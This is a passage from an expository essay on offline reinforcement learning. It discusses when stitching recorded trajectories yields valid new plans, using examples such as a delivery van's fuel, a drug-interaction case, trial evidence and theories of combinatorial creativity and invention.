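A model may also fail to learn from the recordings what an action does. In Push-T, an expert that is far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A model can therefore predict the recordings well by learning that the agent approaches the block, without learning that the agent goes where the action sends it. Nam and colleagues tested this by replacing the recorded actions with others and measuring how much the model's internal state changed. It changed less where the expert's behaviour was most predictable. So a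 model may fail on a new combination even when the parts don't interact, because it could predict the training data without learning each part's effect separately.

### What has to be familiar together

Nam and colleagues also describe a case in which recombination is sure to work. They divide the world into *regimes*, such as free motion, contact and grasping. Within a regime, the next value of each part depends on only a few inputs. The model must recognise the regime correctly and must have learned how each part behaves on the inputs in its data. If every part's own inputs then stay within the range that the data cover for that regime, the state as a whole can be new and the prediction will still be accurate. When the error for part k is at most ε_k, the error for the whole state is at most

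√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²).

Four parts with errors of at most 0.1 each give a total of at most 0.2. This limit applies to one step, and errors can build up over a long plan.

The result points to a rule between the two extremes, in which things that affect each other have to be familiar together and everything else can be familiar separately. In the kitchen, the pan and the stove have to be familiar together because the stove heats the pan, but the salt can be anywhere. If no interaction involves more than two items, the data have to cover at most 4,750 combinations, since there are 190 pairs of items with 25 combined conditions each. That is many more than the 100 facts the part-by-part rule requires, but far fewer than 95 trillion.

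Even when a rule of this kind is correct, an agent may still fail. In Quarters, the boxes hardly affect each other, except that two can't share a cell. Under a part-by-part rule, the arrangement with one box in the diagonal quarter and three at the start counts as familiar, since boxes have stood in all of those cells. But DQN's network took in the whole grid at once, and nothing in its design made it treat the boxes separately, so the arrangement was still new to it. A network like Haramati and colleagues' might do better, but they did not try this test.

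It is harder to find out which things affect each other. If the recordings never show an open gas tap and a lit candle together, a model can fit the recordings perfectly while treating the two as independent. More recordings of the same kind will not correct this error. Judging familiarity part by part is justified when the parts don't interact in ways that the data omit, and the data alone can't establish this. That knowledge has to come from physics, the way the system was built or a deliberate test of the missing combination. The description of the state also has to include the gas.

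## What makes two states count as the same?

Outside grid worlds, most recorded trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same state. Suppose one recording ends with the arm's gripper 40.1 cm above the table and another begins with it at 40.3 cm. If only exact matches count, an agent can't join the two. To stitch them, it needs a rule for which differences to ignore.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues call it *generalised* stitching when one trip leads from the start to w′, another leads from w″ to the goal, and the two trips share no state. A neural network can join the trips by giving similar values to similar states, but such joins are hard to check. Other methods use an explicit rule that people can examine.

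### Close in numbers or close in time

The simplest rule treats two states as the same if the numbers that describe them are close. The goal-swapping method in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* groups states into clusters this way. Ghugare and colleagues varied the number of clusters in two mazes, and every setting beat plain copying. They list the need for a distance measure as a limitation because a good one can be hard to find.

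One difficulty is the choice of units. If a robot records its position in metres and its fuel as a fraction of a tank, the difference between an empty and a full tank counts the same as a difference of one metre in position.

*Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to medical records. It looks for a moment when two patients had similar symptoms, then continues the first patient's record with the rest of the second's. Usually the first patient did badly and the second did well. The symptoms must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 out of 1. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. With raw scores for fever and pain, a patient at (1, 1) and a much sicker one at (3, 3) have a similarity of 1. Patients at (1, 1) and (1, 2) have a similarity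 of 0.949 and narrowly miss the threshold.

The joined records helped most when data were scarce. On simulated patients with eight diseases, a learner with 1,024 records earned an average reward of 15.8, which rose to 35.6 with joined records. With 131,072 records, joining raised the average only from 54.4 to 57.9.

Two states that are close in space can also be many steps apart, just as two points on opposite banks of a river may be ten metres apart but an hour's drive from each other. Baek and colleagues therefore measure closeness in steps. They train a network to place every state at a point in an abstract space, so that the straight-line distance between two points matches the fewest steps between the two states. States within a set number of steps of a cluster's centre join that cluster, whichever recording they come from.

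They tested this in OGBench's giant ant maze with short recordings, where the best of seven earlier methods scored 1.0 out of 100.

| Largest distance from a cluster's centre | Clusters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 12,901 | 80.7 |
| 8 steps | 1,966 | 88.3 |
| 12 steps | 688 | 80.2 |
| 16 steps | 375 | 68.5 |

With a limit of 16 steps, two states in one cluster can be about 32 steps apart, so the agent may treat states as equal when they need different moves. On a task with a robot arm and several objects, varying the limit between 44 and 56 steps made almost no difference, so the right limit depends on the world. Besides the matching rule, the high score depends on how the policy that moves the robot is trained. Training it on random directions instead of nearby subgoals lowered the score in the giant maze from 88.3 to 5.3.

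Straight-line distance is the same in both directions, but the number of steps between two states often isn't. For example, a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but need fifty to climb back. Any rule based on straight-line distance will get at least one of those step counts wrong.

### Testing each join

Rules that treat nearby states as the same assume that an agent in one state can do what the recorded agent did from the other. ASTRO, the method of Yu and colleagues, tests its joins between trajectories with a model that predicts where actions lead, but predicting whole camera images is difficult.

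*Needlework* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026) avoids that prediction. One network takes two recorded moments and proposes actions that might lead from the first to the second. A second network, the *verifier*, takes the same moments and the proposed actions, and estimates whether the actions will reach the second moment and in how many steps. Any short stretch of a recording can serve as a training example, even one from a failed attempt, because its actions did lead from its first moment to its last. For counterexamples, the researchers pair the same actions with a moment that is too far ahead or from a different recording.

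They keep a join between two successful recordings only if it saves time. If the original recording has 100 steps left, but bridging to the other recording takes 10 steps and finishing from there takes 60, the join saves 30 steps.

A policy trained with these bridges beat the strongest alternative by 24 percentage points at folding a sweater and by 18 at putting dishes in a rack, with 50 trials of each task on a real robot. Without the verifier, using the same number of unchecked bridges, success in a simulated task called Transport fell from 53.2% to 20.4%. The gains were at most four points when the original recordings were already nearly optimal.

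The verifier still makes mistakes. Ren and colleagues replayed bridges in three simulated tasks and measured how far the arm and objects ended up from where they should have been. Between 61% and 78% of accepted bridges finished within 5 cm, compared with roughly 17% to 41% of rejected ones. An error of 5 cm may not matter when folding a sweater, but it would when threading a needle.

The researchers end the training example where the bridge ends and let the policy learn the rest from the second recording's own images, rather than assume that the second recording's actions will work from wherever the bridge ends. This protects against small errors of position, which the policy can see and correct, but not against differences that the camera doesn't show.

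### Two trips on one tank

Suppose a delivery van has two recorded trips, A→M and M→G. Each trip began with a full tank and used 60% of it, and the van can't refuel at M.

If the state is only the van's location, the two trips share the waypoint M, and the plan A→M→G consists entirely of familiar states and recorded actions. But the van reaches M with 40% of a tank and runs dry two-thirds of the way to G. Testing the join at M wouldn't reveal the problem, because the van is in the right place and can drive the first part of the second trip exactly as recorded.

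If the state includes fuel, the first trip ends at (M, 40%) and the second begins at (M, 100%). The trips no longer share a state, so the agent correctly makes no plan.

But a more detailed description of the state isn't always better. A third recording, B→M, might use 30% of a tank and end with 70% left. A van from B would then have enough fuel to continue to G, but whether the agent can find this plan depends on how the state is described.

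| What the state includes | A→M→G | B→M→G |
|---|---|---|
| Location | joins, then runs out of fuel | joins and arrives |
| Location and whether the fuel will last to G | no join | joins and arrives |
| Location and exact fuel | no join | no join |
| The whole history of the trip | no join | no join |

The description in the second row gives the best results because it separates 40% from 70% but treats 70% and 100% as the same. Whoever wrote it had to know how much fuel the second trip needs.

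### A state that never repeats

Putting the whole history into the state keeps everything the agent has observed, but it makes stitching impossible. A van that came from A and a van that came from B are then in different states at M and at every point afterwards. Whole histories rarely repeat. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which applies offline learning to scheduling, calculates that with ten options at each of twenty decisions, random choices have a one in 10²⁰ chance of reproducing a particular schedule. The trained scheduler still matched or beat the best method that had produced its data, which is possible because it can combine decisions from different schedules.

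Copying models that take the history as input have the same problem, as the two-log example showed. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) gives a three-state example in which such a model assigns zero probability to the action that completes the best path.

Many agents need some history because they can't observe the full state, a condition called *partial observation*. *Offline RL with Observation Histories* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose sensors don't show what other drivers intend. The car has to infer their intentions from what they have done so far.

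The remedy is to keep a summary of the history. The driver of a van with no fuel gauge can keep track of the kilometres driven since the last fill-up and forget the rest of the trip. In the word game Wordle, the hidden state is a secret word, and each guess reveals something about its letters. Two players who have made the same two guesses in opposite orders have different histories but know the same things about the word, so a good summary should be the same for both.

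A cruder summary keeps only the recent past. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2022) includes policies that use the current observation and at most the last k steps. This works if everything that still matters happened within those k steps.

### When is a description sufficient?

The formal test for missing information is the *Markov condition*. A description satisfies it if, once we know the current state and action, the earlier history tells us nothing more about what happens next:

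P(next state, reward | current state, action, earlier history) = P(next state, reward | current state, action).

The van's location alone fails this test. When two vans leave M for G, we can predict which one will arrive only from their histories. The full history always passes, so we can use the test to find descriptions that leave out too much, but not ones that include too much.

*Bisimulation* defines which states an agent can safely merge. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and is equally likely to lead to each group of bisimilar states. If the van's work ends at G, then (M, 70%) and (M, 100%) are bisimilar, because both vans can make the same deliveries. If the van must then drive from G to a depot, using another 30%, the two states are no longer bisimilar, because the first van reaches G with 10% and is stranded while the second continues. Bisimulation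 ignores the van's colour, as well as any damage that affects neither the reward nor what the agent can do later.

Exact bisimilarity is rare in continuous worlds, so researchers use a distance. For a policy π, Hong and colleagues define the distance between two histories τ and τ′ as

d(τ, τ′) = |r(τ) − r(τ′)| + W₁(P(· | τ), P(· | τ′)),

where r is the average reward that π earns on the next step and P gives the probabilities of what follows. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one set of outcomes into the other. Histories with a small distance go into the same group.

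Hong and colleagues then prove how much reward a pessimistic learner may lose compared with the best policy. Leaving out a smaller term and logarithmic factors, the loss is at most about

√(C · K · H³ / N) + 2H(ε + e).

Here K is the number of groups, H the number of steps in a trajectory, N the amount of data and C the coverage coefficient. ε is the largest distance allowed within a group, and e is the largest error in the learned distance. The first term is the loss from keeping too much detail. Without grouping, K is the number of possible histories, which is at least 10²⁰ with ten possible observations and twenty steps. Reducing K to 1,000 groups cuts the data needed for the same first term by a factor of at least 10¹⁷, if C stays the same. The second term is the loss from merging states that differ. If ε and e add up to 0.05, the learner may lose up to 2 of a possible 20 points over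 those twenty steps.

Hong and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world with a hidden switch. If the agent first walks down, the goal moves to a corner surrounded by lava, and if it first walks right, the goal moves to a safe corner. The best move from a cell can therefore depend on the agent's first steps. Ordinary CQL often took the wrong path at the start. When the researchers also trained its network to match the bisimulation distance, it always took the correct path.

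In a maze of eight rooms that the agent saw only through a camera, the same change raised the average reward from 0.43 to 0.58 when the agent started in the farthest room. When it started in a random room, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.71, which was well within the variation between results. In Wordle the change made almost no difference, and ordinary training was already reducing the bisimulation error without targeting it. Ordinary training therefore leads only some learners to a good summary.

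In practice, the learner doesn't know the true rewards and probabilities, so it estimates them from the recordings. In the van example, every recorded van that left M for G had a full tank, so the data contain no failure that would teach the learner to separate a 40% tank from a full one. Checking whether history improves its predictions wouldn't reveal the difference either.

### A drug the patient no longer takes

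The fuel problem also arises in medicine when a state omits earlier treatment. Suppose a state lists only a patient's symptoms and current prescriptions. In one record, a patient with depression takes fluoxetine, doesn't improve and stops. In another, a patient with the same symptoms and no current prescriptions starts a monoamine oxidase inhibitor (MAOI), an older type of antidepressant, and recovers. The first patient's state just after stopping matches the second patient's state just before starting, so the records can be joined into a plan to stop fluoxetine and start the MAOI.

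Switching from fluoxetine to an MAOI too soon is dangerous, even though both treatments are familiar. Combining the two types of drug can cause serotonin syndrome. *Preoperative evaluation of adult patients before elective, non-cardiothoracic surgery* lists overheating and impaired consciousness, up to coma, among its effects. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events* notes that the body turns fluoxetine into norfluoxetine, an active substance with a long half-life, so the drug can go on acting after the prescription ends. *Pharmacological Monotherapy for Depressive Disorders* advises waiting five weeks between fluoxetine and an MAOI, compared with at least two weeks after other common antidepressants.

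In the example of the gas tap and the candle, the description included both, and only their combination was new. Here the description leaves out one of the two things that interact. Adding the number of days since the last dose of fluoxetine would fix this. A daily record of the last five weeks would also work, but four weeks would be too short.

Shin and colleagues write that treatment decisions should take account of a patient's medical history, but their formal model defines the state as the patient's symptoms. They prove that joined records stay close to real ones if, for some number L,

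‖F(s, a) − F(s′, a)‖ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖,

where F(s, a) is the state that follows treatment a in state s. In other words, the same treatment must have similar results in similar patients. The two patients with depression have identical descriptions, so the right-hand side is zero, yet the same drug helps one and may put the other in a coma. No value of L satisfies the condition.

The proof has another gap, at the join. As Shin and colleagues write the formula, the new record includes the first patient's treatment at the matching moment, then moves to the state that followed the second patient's treatment. If the treatments were different, the record shows one treatment leading to the result of another. The condition above compares the same treatment in two states, so it doesn't cover this case.

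They also tried the method on real intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, where it did better than the alternatives. But they could compare the learned doses only with the doses doctors had given and with statistical estimates of the outcome. Such a test might not reveal a dangerous join, because nobody followed the joined plans.

### When the driver could see the gauge

A missing fact does more damage if the people in the recordings acted on it. Statisticians call such a fact a *hidden confounder* because it affects both the choice of action and the result.

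Suppose the logs contain 100 visits to M, 50 with a full tank and 50 with a tank 40% full. The drivers could see their fuel gauges, so those with full tanks continued to G and the others turned back. But the logs record only location, and all 50 attempts to drive from M to G succeeded, which suggests that the trip always works. A van that continues every time will fail on half of its visits.

If the drivers had decided by coin toss instead of using their gauges, about 25 of 50 attempts would have succeeded, and the learner would have estimated the odds correctly. Their data would therefore have been more reliable than data from drivers who used their gauges.

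Pessimism doesn't solve this problem, because driving from M to G is common in the data. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that the values CQL learns can't handle hidden confounders. It also reports that an agent given only part of the state performed less than half as well as one given all of it. The paper proposes using the confounded recordings only to guide an agent that then learns by acting in the world. That agent can find out that some vans run out of fuel on the way to G.

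## Is a recombined plan new in a sense worth having?

Suppose two drivers each went from a depot to a hospital by way of a market. The first took 20 minutes to reach the market and another 50 to reach the hospital. The second took 40 minutes and then 25. If the times don't depend on who is driving, a third driver could follow the first driver's route to the market and the second driver's route from there, and arrive in 45 minutes. This plan is 20 minutes faster than the best recorded trip, which took 65, even though it visits no new place.

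A plan can be new in the order of its steps, in the start and goal it connects, in how its result compares with every recorded result, or in its end state. It can be new in one of these ways without being new in the others.

| Plan | New order? | New start–goal pair? | Better than every recorded trip? | New end state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot–market–hospital, joined at the market | yes | no | yes | no |
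| A→M→G, from the example of the two logs | yes | yes | no, B→M→G also earned 10 | no |
| A–B–C, in the delivery town | yes | yes | depends on what C is worth | yes |

Stitching can produce the first two plans but not the third, because C isn't in the data.

A new order usually matters only because it leads to a new pair or a better result, but people value some orders for themselves, such as the order of notes in a tune. Suppose a robot that has pressed every piano key before plays a new tune. The keyboard looks the same after the last note as it did before the first, so a state that covers only the keyboard can't distinguish a good tune from the same notes in a bad order. The state has to include the notes already played, and then every new tune ends in a state that nobody has recorded.

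### Three kinds of creativity

In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are new and valuable. An idea may be new only to the person who has it or new in all of history. She distinguishes three ways people come up with such ideas.

*Combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. *Exploratory* creativity searches a style of thinking whose rules determine what is possible, such as a school of painting or a theory of molecules. *Transformational* creativity changes one of those rules. Boden's example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who dropped the assumption that the carbon atoms in an organic molecule must form an open string. This allowed benzene to be a ring and made a whole new area of chemistry possible.

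Stitching looks combinational because it joins familiar pieces. It is also exploration, because the recorded moves work like a grammar that determines every route the agent could assemble, and the agent searches among those routes. The state-constrained rule changes this grammar slightly by adding untried moves between familiar states. Boden would probably still call this exploration, because she suggests counting superficial changes to a style as part of exploring it.

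The case against calling stitching creative comes from Boden's earlier *Precis of The creative mind* (1994), which separates ideas that are merely new from ideas that are radically original. An idea is merely new if the rules that produce familiar ideas could also have produced it. By that definition, a stitched route is merely new, like Boden's example of a sentence about deckchairs on a mountaintop, which probably nobody had thought of before but which any competent speaker of English could have made.

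However, the result of this test depends on which rules we use. If the rules are the fixed habits of the delivery town's two drivers, neither could have driven from A to F, so the stitched plan A–B–E–F counts as radically original. If the rules are the recorded moves, the route was always possible, so the plan is not radically original. Both answers are correct, because Boden accepts that we always judge originality against a particular set of rules.

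She also takes the humbler kinds of creativity seriously. She writes that most of the historically new work by professional artists and scientists is exploratory, and that even Mozart, Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring. Her main doubt about combination by computers is whether they can judge the value of what they produce. A program can generate new combinations endlessly, but it has difficulty discarding the dull ones, because that takes the kind of knowledge that lets a reader see why Shakespeare compared sleep to someone mending a sleeve. A stitching agent avoids this difficulty when its task has a clear reward, because it can rank combinations by their estimated value, but it couldn't do this for poetry, which has no such reward.

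A rule that keeps an agent to familiar states can still allow transformational creativity, even though it seems to forbid it, because Boden's rules govern ideas and the agent's rule governs situations in the world. Benzene was already a ring when Kekulé first thought of it as one, and he could have had the idea at an ordinary desk. The agent's rule would exclude such an idea only if the description of a state included what the agent is thinking.

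### Training a language model on the parts

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) based the tests of mathematical reasoning in *OMEGA* on Boden's three kinds of creativity. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 problems at a time, then tested it on a kind of problem that training had not included.

The exploratory tests were harder versions of the training problems. On one family of logic puzzles, training raised accuracy by 61 percentage points at the difficulty levels it covered and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points.

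For the compositional tests, the model practised two skills separately and then needed both at once. One pair of skills was finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. A test problem then asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

Once both polynomials are factored, the answer is x² + 1. Someone with both skills still has to notice that a factor shared by two polynomials plays the same role as a factor shared by two numbers. This resembles deciding when two states count as the same, because combining the skills requires ignoring the difference between numbers and polynomials.

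After training, accuracy on the separate skills was often above 69%, though on one pattern-matching skill it rose only from 6% to 22%. Accuracy on the combined problems mostly rose by about 6 points or less. Training on common divisors and polynomial roots did not improve accuracy on problems that needed both.

Two other pairs of skills did better, with gains of 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in a pair with a similar one, the gain shrank considerably, and replacing both often removed or reversed it. In these cases, then, the benefit to the whole task depended on practising the right parts.

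The transformative tests required a different method from the one learned in training. For example, the model learned to work through each case to count the five-letter words that can be formed from a small set of letters. It was then tested on how many words of length n can be formed from three letters, each available n − 1 times. Here it is easier to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that would use one letter n times. Accuracy on such tests stayed low after training and was often 0%. On matrix rank problems, training raised accuracy on the familiar version by 56 percentage points but lowered it on the unconventional version from about 70% to about 40%.

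That last result also shows a limit of the experiment, since the model could already solve most of the matrix problems that supposedly needed a new method before this training, presumably because of what it had learned earlier. The tests therefore measure what one training method added to one small model, and are a poor guide to what larger or more recent models can combine. Sun and colleagues did test four leading models of early 2025, but only on problems of increasing difficulty, and much stronger systems have appeared since.

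### Fish oil and cold fingers

In 1986 Don Swanson, of the University of Chicago's library school, made a medical discovery by joining articles that nobody had connected. *EpiphaNet* describes his search. A few reports on patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold can cut off blood flow to the fingers, mentioned unusually thick blood and unusually stiff red cells. Swanson then looked for articles about these blood factors that didn't mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. He proposed that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

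The two sets of articles didn't cite each other. In *Medical literature as a potential source of new knowledge* (1990), Swanson argued that two such literatures can together support conclusions that neither supports alone. The blood factors work like a waypoint, linking a treatment to a disease that nobody had connected it with before. The plan also ends in a familiar state, fingers that stay warm in the cold, and it uses fish oil, which people already took.

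Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College then tested fish oil on 32 patients and reported the results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Each patient took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the researchers knew which. The researchers cooled the patients' hands in water and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. After six weeks of fish oil, the median time had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes.

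The benefit appeared in patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, but not in those with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease such as scleroderma. Among primary patients whose blood flow had stopped in the first test, 5 of 11 taking fish oil no longer had an attack at a later visit, compared with 1 of 9 taking olive oil. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.05, but an exact test on these counts alone gives about 0.16, so the evidence is weaker than reported.

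Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, presented the trial as support for his method. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, calls it proof that fish oil can relieve the symptoms, but a single trial with 32 patients is weaker evidence than that. *Cold responses and hormonal echoes*, a review of Raynaud's research, cites the same trial and says only that the fatty acids in fish oil may reduce the severity of symptoms. Frech, Frech and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Strategies for a Pharmaceutical Approach to Pain*, report that the United States still has no approved treatment for the condition.

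The difference between the two groups of patients also suggests that the join may have been too broad. "Has Raynaud's" covers people whose blood flow fails for different reasons, just as "is at M" covered vans with different amounts of fuel. Swanson could not tell from his reading whether the same treatment would work for both groups, and it took a trial to find out.

It is also unclear how often joins of this kind succeed. According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, a decade passed before other researchers reported any test of Swanson's method, and later studies nearly always checked whether a program could rediscover his early findings. Because those findings were already known, we learn little from such tests about how many of a program's new suggestions are right.

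There are too many possible joins to test them all. Wren's program scanned 12.9 million abstracts and found 10.9 million links among 112,805 genes, diseases, drugs and other subjects. These subjects could form about 6.4 billion pairs, so the abstracts directly linked about one pair in 585. But a few subjects have so many links that almost any two subjects are connected through a third. "Blood" appears in 17.5% of the abstracts, so two subjects that are both linked to blood may have little else in common.

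Wren's remedy is to compare how often two terms occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

score = P(A and B) / [P(A) · P(B)].

If each term appears in 10% of abstracts, both would appear together in 1% by chance. If they actually appear together in 5%, the score is 5. For a join from A through B to C, one of his methods uses the lower of the two scores, because the join is only as strong as its weaker link. This ranks specific connections above vague ones, but a high score doesn't mean that a treatment will work.

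### Two centuries of patents

We can't tell from one successful join how much invention comes from recombination. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues tried to measure this in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), using US patents from 1790 to 2010. The Patent Office gives each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. There are about 161,000 codes, including one for measuring and testing with certain superconductors.

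Of all the patents, 77% have at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, and that share has fallen to about 12%. Youn and colleagues also counted how often a patent brings in a set of codes that no earlier patent had. If five patents have the codes A, AB, AB, CDE and E, they contain four different sets, because the third patent repeats the second. Over two centuries the number of sets grew steadily with the number of patents:

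new sets of codes = 0.6 × new patents.

About 60% of patents introduced a new set of codes, and the rest reused an old one. A new set isn't a demanding standard, since 161,000 codes can form nearly 13 billion pairs. Inventors choosing at random would almost never have repeated a set, so the repeats suggest that they mostly work close to existing combinations. About half of recent patents with several codes also draw all of them from one broad class of technology, compared with about 30% in the decades after the Second World War.

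The number of codes, by contrast, almost stopped growing once it reached about 150,000 in the late nineteenth century. Youn and colleagues conclude that invention comes almost entirely from combining existing technologies. But when the Patent Office creates a code, it also applies it to any older patents that fit. A code created in 1990 can therefore first appear in the record on a patent from 1880, which would make new technologies look rarer than they were. The codes also cover only the technologies relevant to what is new about an invention, not everything it contains.

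Scientific papers show a similar mix of old and new. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukerjee and colleagues (2013) compared how often two journals appear together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers with how often they would by chance. They expressed the difference as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below chance. A paper's median score shows how conventional its references are overall, and its 10th percentile shows whether they include some unusual pairs.

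Most papers are very conventional. *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact* reports that over half of papers from the 1980s and 1990s had a median score above 64, and fewer than 4% had a median below 0. In 41% of papers, at least a tenth of the pairs scored below 0, meaning they were rarer than chance. Papers that combined an exceptionally conventional base with some unusual pairs were twice as likely to be highly cited. Uzzi and colleagues also found that teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to add new combinations to familiar knowledge.

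The most cited papers therefore resemble stitched plans with long familiar stretches and a few unusual joins. Citations measure attention, though, not necessarily value. Measuring novelty from reference lists would also make any paper look like a combination of existing work, even one that reported an entirely new particle, because a reference list can only contain work that already exists.

### Known parts, unknown object

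The patent study doesn't show that an agent kept to familiar states could make most inventions, even if most inventions recombine known things. Patents mostly combine technologies in one object, where they work at the same time, while stitching arranges whole situations one after another.

Youn and colleagues give the light bulb as an example of a combination, since it needs electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb. Before somebody built the first bulb, people could have recorded each of these separately, but not a filament glowing in gas behind glass. A plan to build one ends in that new state, even though every component is familiar. The same is true of the laser, which combines mirrors, a medium that amplifies light and a light source of the right wavelength.

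A rule that judges familiarity part by part would allow the bulb, but the rule is reliable only if the data cover every way the parts affect each other. The bulb works because its parts affect each other. Current heats the filament, and the inert gas keeps the filament from burning up as it would in air. If an invention's parts had no effect on one another, combining them would usually be no more useful than having them separately. The rule is therefore least reliable for many of the combinations most worth making.

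Patents for processes may come closer to stitching. A new way to make an existing chemical could consist of known steps in a new order. Youn and colleagues didn't count such patents separately, so we can't tell from their figures what share of inventions an agent could reach through familiar states. To find out, someone would have to check whether each invention's end state, and every state on the way to it, had occurred before.

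### When inventions become ingredients

The products of recombination can also become ingredients for later inventions. The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on this idea in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), which Youn and colleagues cite. In his account, people make new ideas by combining old ones, and can then combine each success with every other idea. Ten ideas form 45 pairs, so if one pair in five produces a useful idea, the first round adds nine ideas that can be combined in the next.

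| Round | Ideas available | New pairs to try | New ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 2 | 19 | 126 | 25 |
| 3 | 44 | 775 | 155 |
| 4 | 199 | 18,755 | 3,751 |

The stock roughly doubles in the first round and grows more than fourfold in the third, faster than exponential growth. This can't continue, because people soon have more pairs than they can test. If they can test only 100 pairs per round, they gain at most 20 ideas per round, however many pairs remain untested. Weitzman concluded that growth may be limited by people's capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones, not by a shortage of possible ideas.

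An agent kept strictly to familiar states doesn't get this growth, because its plans never add a state to the stock. However many new routes the delivery robot drives, it still has only seven familiar crossings. The part-by-part rule allows trillions of arrangements of the kitchen, but they all contain the same items. For the stock to grow, a person has to make the first example of something new, or let the agent make it as an exception, and then approve it as familiar for later plans. The stock would then grow only as fast as people could check the additions.

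## Can the most valuable plans avoid unfamiliar states?

If a person has to approve every addition to what an agent counts as familiar, it matters how often a good plan needs one.

A plan's value here is how much better things turn out under it than under the best plan people were already using. Surgeons save many lives by washing their hands, but an agent that proposed this today would add nothing. A valuable plan therefore has to be new in some way. It may produce something nobody had before, or it may only show that one existing practice works better than the others.

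The table lists the states in four plans that made a large difference or may still make one. It describes each state once in outline and once in detail, because a state can be familiar in outline but new in detail.

| Plan | State | Familiar in outline? | New in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone for COVID-19 | patient in hospital, short of breath | yes | the virus |
| Dexamethasone for COVID-19 | patient taking the drug | yes | the drug with this disease, until early 2020 |
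| Dexamethasone for COVID-19 | End: patient recovers | yes | little |
| Vaccine against a new virus | vaccine in a vial | yes | the molecule |
| Vaccine against a new virus | volunteer after an injection | yes | a body containing that molecule |
| Vaccine against a new virus | End: people immune to the virus | yes | immunity to this virus from a vaccine |
| First chain reaction, 1942 | small piles of uranium and graphite | not at first | each size and arrangement |
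| First chain reaction, 1942 | large pile, nearly finished | yes | its size |
| First chain reaction, 1942 | End: reaction that sustains itself | no | the reaction itself |
| AI proof of an open problem | computer holding part of a proof | yes | the intermediate results |
| AI proof of an open problem | End: finished proof | yes | a proof of this statement |

Of the four plans, only the chain reaction ended in a state that was new even when described broadly. All four included something new in detail, but in the dexamethasone plan most of the novelty came from the virus rather than the doctors' actions.

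### An old drug for a new disease

Dexamethasone is a cheap glucocorticoid, a type of steroid that reduces inflammation, and doctors had used it for about sixty years when COVID-19 appeared. *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2021) describes how doctors disagreed about giving glucocorticoids to COVID-19 patients. Many guidelines advised against them, Chinese guidelines recommended them for severe cases, and in some groups of patients as many as half received them.

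So doctors were already carrying out this plan, but they lacked a reliable estimate of its value. If they gave steroids mainly to the sickest patients, comparing treated patients with untreated ones could make the drug look harmful even if it worked. The logs of the vans whose drivers could see their fuel gauges had the same fault.

The RECOVERY trial removed this problem by assigning patients at random. Across 176 British health service organisations, 2,104 patients received 6 mg of dexamethasone a day for up to ten days, and 4,321 received only usual care. The table shows the share who died within 28 days.

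| Breathing support at the start | Dexamethasone | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

By these raw percentages, the drug prevented one death for about every eight ventilated patients treated and one for about every 34 on oxygen. It showed no benefit in patients who needed no breathing support. Their death rate was higher with the drug, which may be due to chance or to harm from the drug. A state described only as "in hospital with COVID-19" would therefore be too coarse for choosing a treatment.

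This is a good example of a valuable plan made from familiar states, since every step was routine in a hospital. But the patients were already in an unfamiliar state when the plan began. A rule against entering unfamiliar states gives little guidance then, because refusing to treat the patients would not have returned them to a familiar state.

The trial's researchers also tested four other familiar treatments: hydroxychloroquine, lopinavir–ritonavir, azithromycin and convalescent plasma. None of them reduced deaths, so someone choosing among familiar plans still needs a way to find out which ones work.

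### A molecule nobody has made

In 2020, the first volunteers received an RNA vaccine against COVID-19 about two months after researchers published the virus's genetic sequence. The laboratory work, injections and blood tests were all routine, but the vaccine was a molecule that had not existed before. A new artefact like this is an unfamiliar end state, so an agent following the state-constrained rule could not reach it.

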